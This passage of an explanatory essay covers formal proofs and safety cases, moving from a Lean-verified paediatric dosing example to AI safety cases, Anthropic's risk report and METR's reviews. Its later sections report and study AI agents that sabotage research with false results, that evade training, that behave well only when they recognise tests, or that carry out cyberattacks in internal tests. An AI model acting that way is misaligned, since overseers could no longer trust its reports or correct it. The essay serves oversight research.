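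- Someone other than the prover writes the formal statement first, and software confirms that the finished proof is of exactly that statement. The prover then can't change the theorem to suit its proof.
- The overseer tries the definitions on easy cases. A definition of 3-SAT should classify a few small formulas correctly.
- An AI tries to prove the opposite of the statement, or to derive a contradiction from its assumptions. *FormalMATH* (2025) used disproofs to discard bad translations.
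- Two AIs translate the same sentence separately, and a prover tests whether each version implies the other.

The last method is a consistency test, so it doesn't detect misunderstandings that both translators share. All four methods are easier to use when the problem already has an agreed meaning, as most mathematical problems do.

### The dosing program in Lean

The dosing argument is simple enough to formalise. As before, M is the cap, T is the toxic level, *w* is the child's weight and *r* is the number in the weight field.

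```
theorem dose_safe (M T w r dose : ℝ)
    (weight_pos   : 0 < w)
    (below_toxic  : M < T)
    (in_kilograms : r = w)
    (capped       : dose ≤ M * r) :
    dose < T * w :=
  calc dose ≤ M * r := capped
    _ = M * w := by rw [in_kilograms]
    _ < T * w := mul_lt_mul_of_pos_right below_toxic weight_pos
```

The last three lines are the algebra from the original argument. Lean also requires the premise that the child weighs more than zero, which an argument written for people would leave out. If the weight were 0, the dose and the limit would both be 0, so the dose would not be below the limit.

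The whole difficulty of the original argument is in knowing whether the premise "in_kilograms" is true, and Lean can't check that. In the file, *r* and *w* are just two real numbers, and nothing connects them to a nurse's entry or a reading on a scale. If a nurse enters pounds, the theorem is still true, but it no longer applies to that child. The premise's name doesn't guarantee the unit either, because the kernel would accept the same proof if the premise were called "in_pounds".

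Formalising the argument still has a practical benefit. Suppose the hospital replaces "in_kilograms" with the weaker premise that *r* is at most 2.21 × *w*, which allows for entries in pounds. The proof now needs 2.21 × M to be less than T, which is true when M is 5 and T is 15. If a doctor later tries to raise M to 10, the proof will need 22.1 to be less than 15, so Lean will reject the change. The doctor approved this change under the written argument, which gave the wrong reason.

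### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to apply this approach to AI systems that act in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a developer should provide three things:

- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't

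A machine-checked proof is attractive because it covers every situation in the model, while a test covers only the situations someone tried. An AI that behaves well only when it recognises a test couldn't be proved to behave well if the model also covers its behaviour in use. People wouldn't need to trust the AI that wrote the proof or understand how it works, because a simple program would check the proof. Proofs have also become much faster to produce. By November 2026, Anthropic's agents could formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, down from 11 days.

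Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), objects that such a proof is about the model and guarantees nothing about the physical world. One premise of the dosing theorem has this problem. For the most serious threats, such as an AI that designs a dangerous virus, he doubts anyone can model the relevant biology in enough detail. He also points out that a proof depends on facts about where the system runs, so people would have to keep inspecting that place as well as the proof.

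Proponents don't require a perfect model. A model can include uncertainty, and the proof can then bound the risk. But the evidence needed for a useful bound may be hard to collect. Suppose each weight entry has a probability *q* of being wrong, and a hospital makes 10,000 entries. The probability of at least one wrong entry is then at most 10,000 × *q*. To guarantee that this is no more than 1%, *q* must be at most one in a million. To establish that with 95% confidence, the hospital would have to reweigh about three million randomly sampled children and find no mismatches.

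Changing the ward to make the premise easier to justify would be more practical. A scale could send weights in kilograms straight to the record, and the program could refuse to calculate a dose if the connection failed. Proponents of guaranteed safety similarly suggest monitoring whether the world still fits the model and switching to a safer mode when it doesn't. This approach works best for narrow systems in controlled settings and much less well for a general assistant with internet access.

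The specification can also be incomplete. A program that never gives children any medicine satisfies "dose_safe". Doctors would have to add a minimum dose, then exceptions for allergies, kidney disease and other drugs, and they would probably still forget something. Writing down what counts as harm from a general-purpose AI would be far harder.

A stronger AI could help write both the world model and the specification, and for anything as complicated as a hospital, it might have to. The overseer would then be relying on the AI again for claims about the world, although she could test some of them. For example, if the world model gives the share of weights that staff enter in pounds, she can compare that figure with what happens on the ward.

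## What has safety engineering learned from checking logic and evidence separately?

The problem with the dosing theorem was familiar to engineers long before AI systems could write proofs. They can prove that a program meets its specification, but somebody still has to decide whether the specification is right and whether people will use the program as its designers expect. Developers in several industries have to present their full reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Engineers also write them for railways, nuclear plants and military aircraft.

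The broader term "assurance case" covers arguments about other properties, such as security. NCC Group (2024), a security company, defines one as documented evidence that gives "a convincing and valid argument" that people can depend on a system in a particular use and environment. The definition sets two standards, since an argument can be convincing or valid without being both.

### A safety case for the dosing program

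Many engineers draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. A goal is a claim that the developer has to establish, and a strategy explains how smaller goals support a larger one. At the bottom are items of evidence, which GSN calls "solutions". Part of a safety case for the dosing program might look like this:

| Label | Kind | Content | Rests on |
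|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal | No child on the wards gets a toxic dose | S1 |
| S1 | Strategy | Compare the largest dose the program allows with the toxic dose | G2, G3, G4 |
| G2 | Goal | The program caps every dose at M mg per kg of recorded weight | E1 |
| G3 | Goal | M is below the toxic level for these children | E2 |
| G4 | Goal | Every recorded weight is the child's weight in kilograms | E3 |
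| E1 | Evidence | A machine-checked proof about the code | – |
| E2 | Evidence | Published toxicity studies | – |
| E3 | Evidence | 2,000 randomly chosen children whom staff weighed again, with no mismatch | – |

An overseer who knows nothing about medicine can see that every goal has support and that no goal is used to support itself. She can also ask whether G2, G3 and G4 together guarantee G1. They don't, because a nurse could give a child more than the program allows. But GSN lets the author write any explanation as a strategy, so a reader could easily miss the gap.

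### Rushby's two kinds of step

John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, wanted software to find gaps in safety arguments. In *Formalism in Safety Cases* (2010), he examined what it would take to check these arguments mechanically, and in *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases* (2013), he explained the limits of doing so. A safety case depends on how complete and accurate our knowledge of the system is, and on how well we reason from that knowledge. Rushby thinks judging the knowledge takes human experience and insight, but software can in principle check the reasoning.

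In slides from 2017, he therefore allows only two kinds of step:

- A reasoning step goes from smaller claims to a larger one. The smaller claims must together guarantee the larger one, so software can check the step.
- An evidential step goes from evidence to a claim. People have to weigh the evidence, because it comes from the real world and never quite guarantees the claim.

If a step mixes claims with evidence, the author has to separate them by adding a subclaim. Suppose G4 rests on both the reweighing of the 2,000 children and a claim that the ward's scales are accurate. The author would add the subclaim that recorded weights match the scales' readings in kilograms, and the reweighing would support only that subclaim. G4 would then follow logically from the two claims. The separation also shows that the scales' accuracy needs its own evidence, because if staff used the same faulty scales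 both times, the weights would match and still be wrong.

Software that checked the step to G1 would reject it until someone added a fifth goal for the unstated premise that staff give no more than the program allows. The author would then have to find evidence for this goal too.

Some engineers object that important steps in a safety case aren't deductive. A typical example is "we have dealt with every hazard on our list, so the system is safe". Rushby's method would turn this into a valid argument by adding the premise that the list is complete. This moves the doubt from the inference to a premise. People still have to deal with the doubt, but a reviewer can now see the premise and ask what evidence there is for it.

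Rushby hopes that automated checks will save "the precious resource of human insight and wisdom" for the places that need it. In slides from an April 2013 talk, he traces all aviation software incidents to the step where engineers turn requirements for the whole system into requirements for the software. He says they manage the programming itself fairly well. If he is right, a proof that the code caps the dose checks the part engineers already do well, and reviewers should spend most of their time on goals like G4.

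### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and Rushby developed these ideas into a method called Assurance 2.0, introduced in a 2020 manifesto. Each reasoning step gets a "side claim" that explains why the smaller claims are enough to establish the larger one. For example, someone who argues that a hospital is safe because each listed ward is safe needs the side claim that the list includes every ward.

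Reviewers also record "defeaters", reasons to doubt a claim or a step. The author has to answer each one or openly accept it as a remaining doubt. Defeaters resemble the attacks in Dung's graphs, but people have to judge whether an answer is good enough, rather than accept it because nobody has replied to it. Bloomfield and Rushby want a case to be "indefeasible", meaning that its reviewers have looked hard for doubts and are confident that no credible new information would change the decision.

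For evidence, they recommend asking how well it distinguishes a claim from its alternatives. One measure is the factor by which a Bayesian would multiply the odds of the claim. If every weight is right, a sample of 2,000 children will show no mismatch. If one weight in a thousand is wrong, the chance of this result is 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 14%, so the result is about seven times as probable if all the weights are right. If only one weight in 100,000 is wrong, the chance is 98%, and the sample hardly distinguishes the two possibilities.

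Software can do this calculation, but somebody has to decide which alternatives to compare. The sample gives almost no evidence about whether night staff will start entering weights in pounds next month, after the hospital buys American scales, and nobody would have found that possibility by using a formula.

### Has formalising these arguments helped?

Patrick Graydon is the strongest sceptic, in *Formal Assurance Arguments: A Solution in Search of a Problem?* (2015). He accepts that engineers can sometimes prove that code matches a formal specification, but he doubts that formalising the rest of a safety case improves it, or improves it enough to be worth doing. He surveyed the proposals, found no evidence that settled the matter, and called for experiments.

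One of Graydon's concerns is that formalisation could limit the audience. A ward nurse who can't read the formula for G4 can't object that her colleagues sometimes type pounds, even though she may know this best. In *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation*, Rushby wants a safety case's reasoning to approach the standard of a mathematical proof, but he agrees that readers should be able to grasp the argument, explore it and challenge it.

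Nemouchi, Foster and colleagues (2019) tried to serve both purposes by putting assurance cases into a proof assistant while acknowledging that people are their main readers. Assurance 2.0 also leaves the claims in ordinary language. These designs address Graydon's objection about the audience, but not his question of whether reviewers who use them make better decisions. Researchers could settle that by planting errors in safety cases and comparing how many errors reviewers find with and without these designs.

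### Fallacies in real safety cases

How much such tools can help depends on which mistakes people make. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Holloway and Knight found a significant number of fallacies in three industrial safety cases and listed fallacies that reviewers should look for. The table below applies some of these to the dosing program, with an assessment of whether software that checks only logic could find them.

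| Fallacy | Example | Could a logic check find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Circular argument | The weights must be right because the program would reject wrong ones, and it would reject them because it compares them with the recorded weights | Yes |
| Fallacious composition | The program is safe and the scales are safe, so the ward is safe | Yes, because a premise is missing |
| Equivocation | "Dose" means one dose in one step and a day's total in another | Only if someone separates the meanings first |
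| Unrepresentative sample | Staff reweighed only children who came in during the day | No |
| Arguing from ignorance | Nobody has reported an overdose, so there hasn't been one | Only if someone states the missing premise |
| Omission of key evidence | The developer leaves out a failed audit | No |

A logic check would catch some of these errors, but a reviewer needs to know something about hospitals to find the others. In the example of arguing from ignorance, the software could require the premise that staff would have reported any overdose. Once that premise was added, the software would accept the argument, although the premise may well be false.

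The study shows that flawed reasoning gets into professionally written safety cases, so structural checks have errors to find. Three safety cases are too few to show how common each fallacy is across industries. In *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016) note that people still reviewed these arguments by hand and that the necessary expertise is expensive. They proposed software to look for fallacies.

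### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot air duct. BAE Systems had drawn up the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence over the preceding years.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led the official inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that many of the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems presented the work as finished with about 40% of the hazards still "open" and about 30% "unclassified". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the sign-off without reading the reports properly.

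A structural check would have revealed the unfinished hazard analyses, because anyone can count the goals that have no support. But it wouldn't have saved the aircraft if people had filled those gaps with equally poor evidence. The safety case considered a fire in the part of the aircraft where this one started but rated it improbable, though fuel leaks were common on Nimrods. A reviewer could have found that mistake only by looking at maintenance records or the aircraft.

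Haddon-Cave wanted organisations to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have people who know the system write them. He also proposed calling them "risk cases" so that authors would look for dangers instead of defending a conclusion they already believed. People can follow this advice without understanding logic, which suggests that he thought the main problem was how people gathered and read the evidence.

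### A safety case based on debate

AI researchers have borrowed the safety case for systems that may soon be too capable for people to supervise directly. In *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate* (2025), Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau and colleagues at AISI consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It could sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. The developer trains it through debate to be honest and goes on training it while it is in use. The safety case has four key claims:

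1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. The agent won't become much less honest during use.
4. The company can tolerate some errors where it uses the agent.

All four claims are needed because an honest agent could become dishonest later, and a mostly honest one will still sometimes lie. Suppose a mostly honest agent completes 10,000 tasks and lies in 0.1% of them. The company will get ten false results, which may not matter if a saboteur would need hundreds. But it could be disastrous if one of the ten is about whether the next model is safe to release.

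The evidence for the claims doesn't exist yet. The first claim requires that training make the agent try enough different strategies, even if the agent deliberately avoids some to keep training from changing its behaviour. The second requires human judges whose mistakes don't consistently favour false answers, and a solution to obfuscated arguments, which prover-estimator debate attempts to provide. The third requires that training correct new dishonesty before it does serious harm, and the fourth fails wherever a single mistake could be catastrophic.

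Buhl and colleagues call their work a sketch because they know about these gaps and want to find more. AISI's alignment team uses such sketches to choose research problems. It writes out the argument it wants to be able to make, identifies the claims that nobody can yet support, and asks specialists to work on them. This is the weak version of the structural proposal, and it doesn't require anyone to believe the argument's conclusion. It can still mislead researchers if the sketch leaves out a necessary claim, because nobody will look for evidence to support that claim.

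### Anthropic's risk report

Some developers already publish arguments of this kind about their own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues in eight numbered claims that its models pose a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic rated this risk "very low" in February and raised its estimate after three of its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests.

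Claim 3 is that severe misalignment which affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and which nobody has detected, is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports it with four subclaims:

| Source of evidence | Anthropic's estimate of such misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier models | Unlikely |
| Experiments with training designed to cause problems | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training these models received | Somewhat unlikely |
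| Tests of these models' alignment | Unlikely |

The conclusion is stronger than any of the four subclaims, which can be reasonable because separate pieces of evidence can add up. Suppose the odds of misalignment start out even, and each of the four pieces of evidence on its own would divide those odds by four. If the pieces are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 256, a probability of about 0.4%. If all four reflect the same underlying fact, the odds fall only to 1 to 4, a probability of 20%.

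A reader can see from the argument's structure that independence matters, but not whether the sources are independent. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that recognises tests could behave well in them whatever its goals. Earlier models might have done the same, so the first and last rows could share a weakness.

### What METR saw in the internal version

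METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight". They used only the internal version of the report and didn't investigate Anthropic's systems themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

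Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The models' limits won't last, so if the risk is low because a model couldn't do much harm, the next model needs a new argument, just as the dosing program did when a doctor wanted to raise M.

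The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Several of Anthropic's claims about preventing harm depend on that monitoring. A member of the public could have checked how those claims fit together and found nothing wrong, because the information that weakened them was missing from the public version.

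Evidence from outside a report can also strengthen its conclusion. In March, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage. METR agreed with the conclusion, though it found several subclaims weak and noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed. It said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That is some evidence against frequent sabotage, but only weak evidence that the model isn't waiting for a better opportunity.

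METR got much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered another part of the August report, about AI speeding up AI research. METR drew on a private version of the report and extensive internal data. In May, it had concluded that Anthropic's previous report didn't adequately support its conclusion on this subject. Anthropic now said, less confidently than before, that its models hadn't reached its early warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the threshold by then.

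### Evidence that outsiders can't see

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) questions whether checking safety cases should be the priority. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks AI companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove cleanly. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence, as scientists do, than test the claims a company has chosen to make. She also wants them to publish as much of that evidence as possible, so that readers can reach their own conclusions and judge the investigators' work.

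A defender of safety cases could reply that a structured argument helps investigators decide what evidence to look for, as AISI's sketches do. Both approaches could work together, but neither helps an outside reader much if the evidence stays secret. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping Anthropic's competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

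Even people with full access had to use judgement, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Outside readers can't weigh those interpretations themselves, so they face Goldman's problem of deciding which expert to trust.
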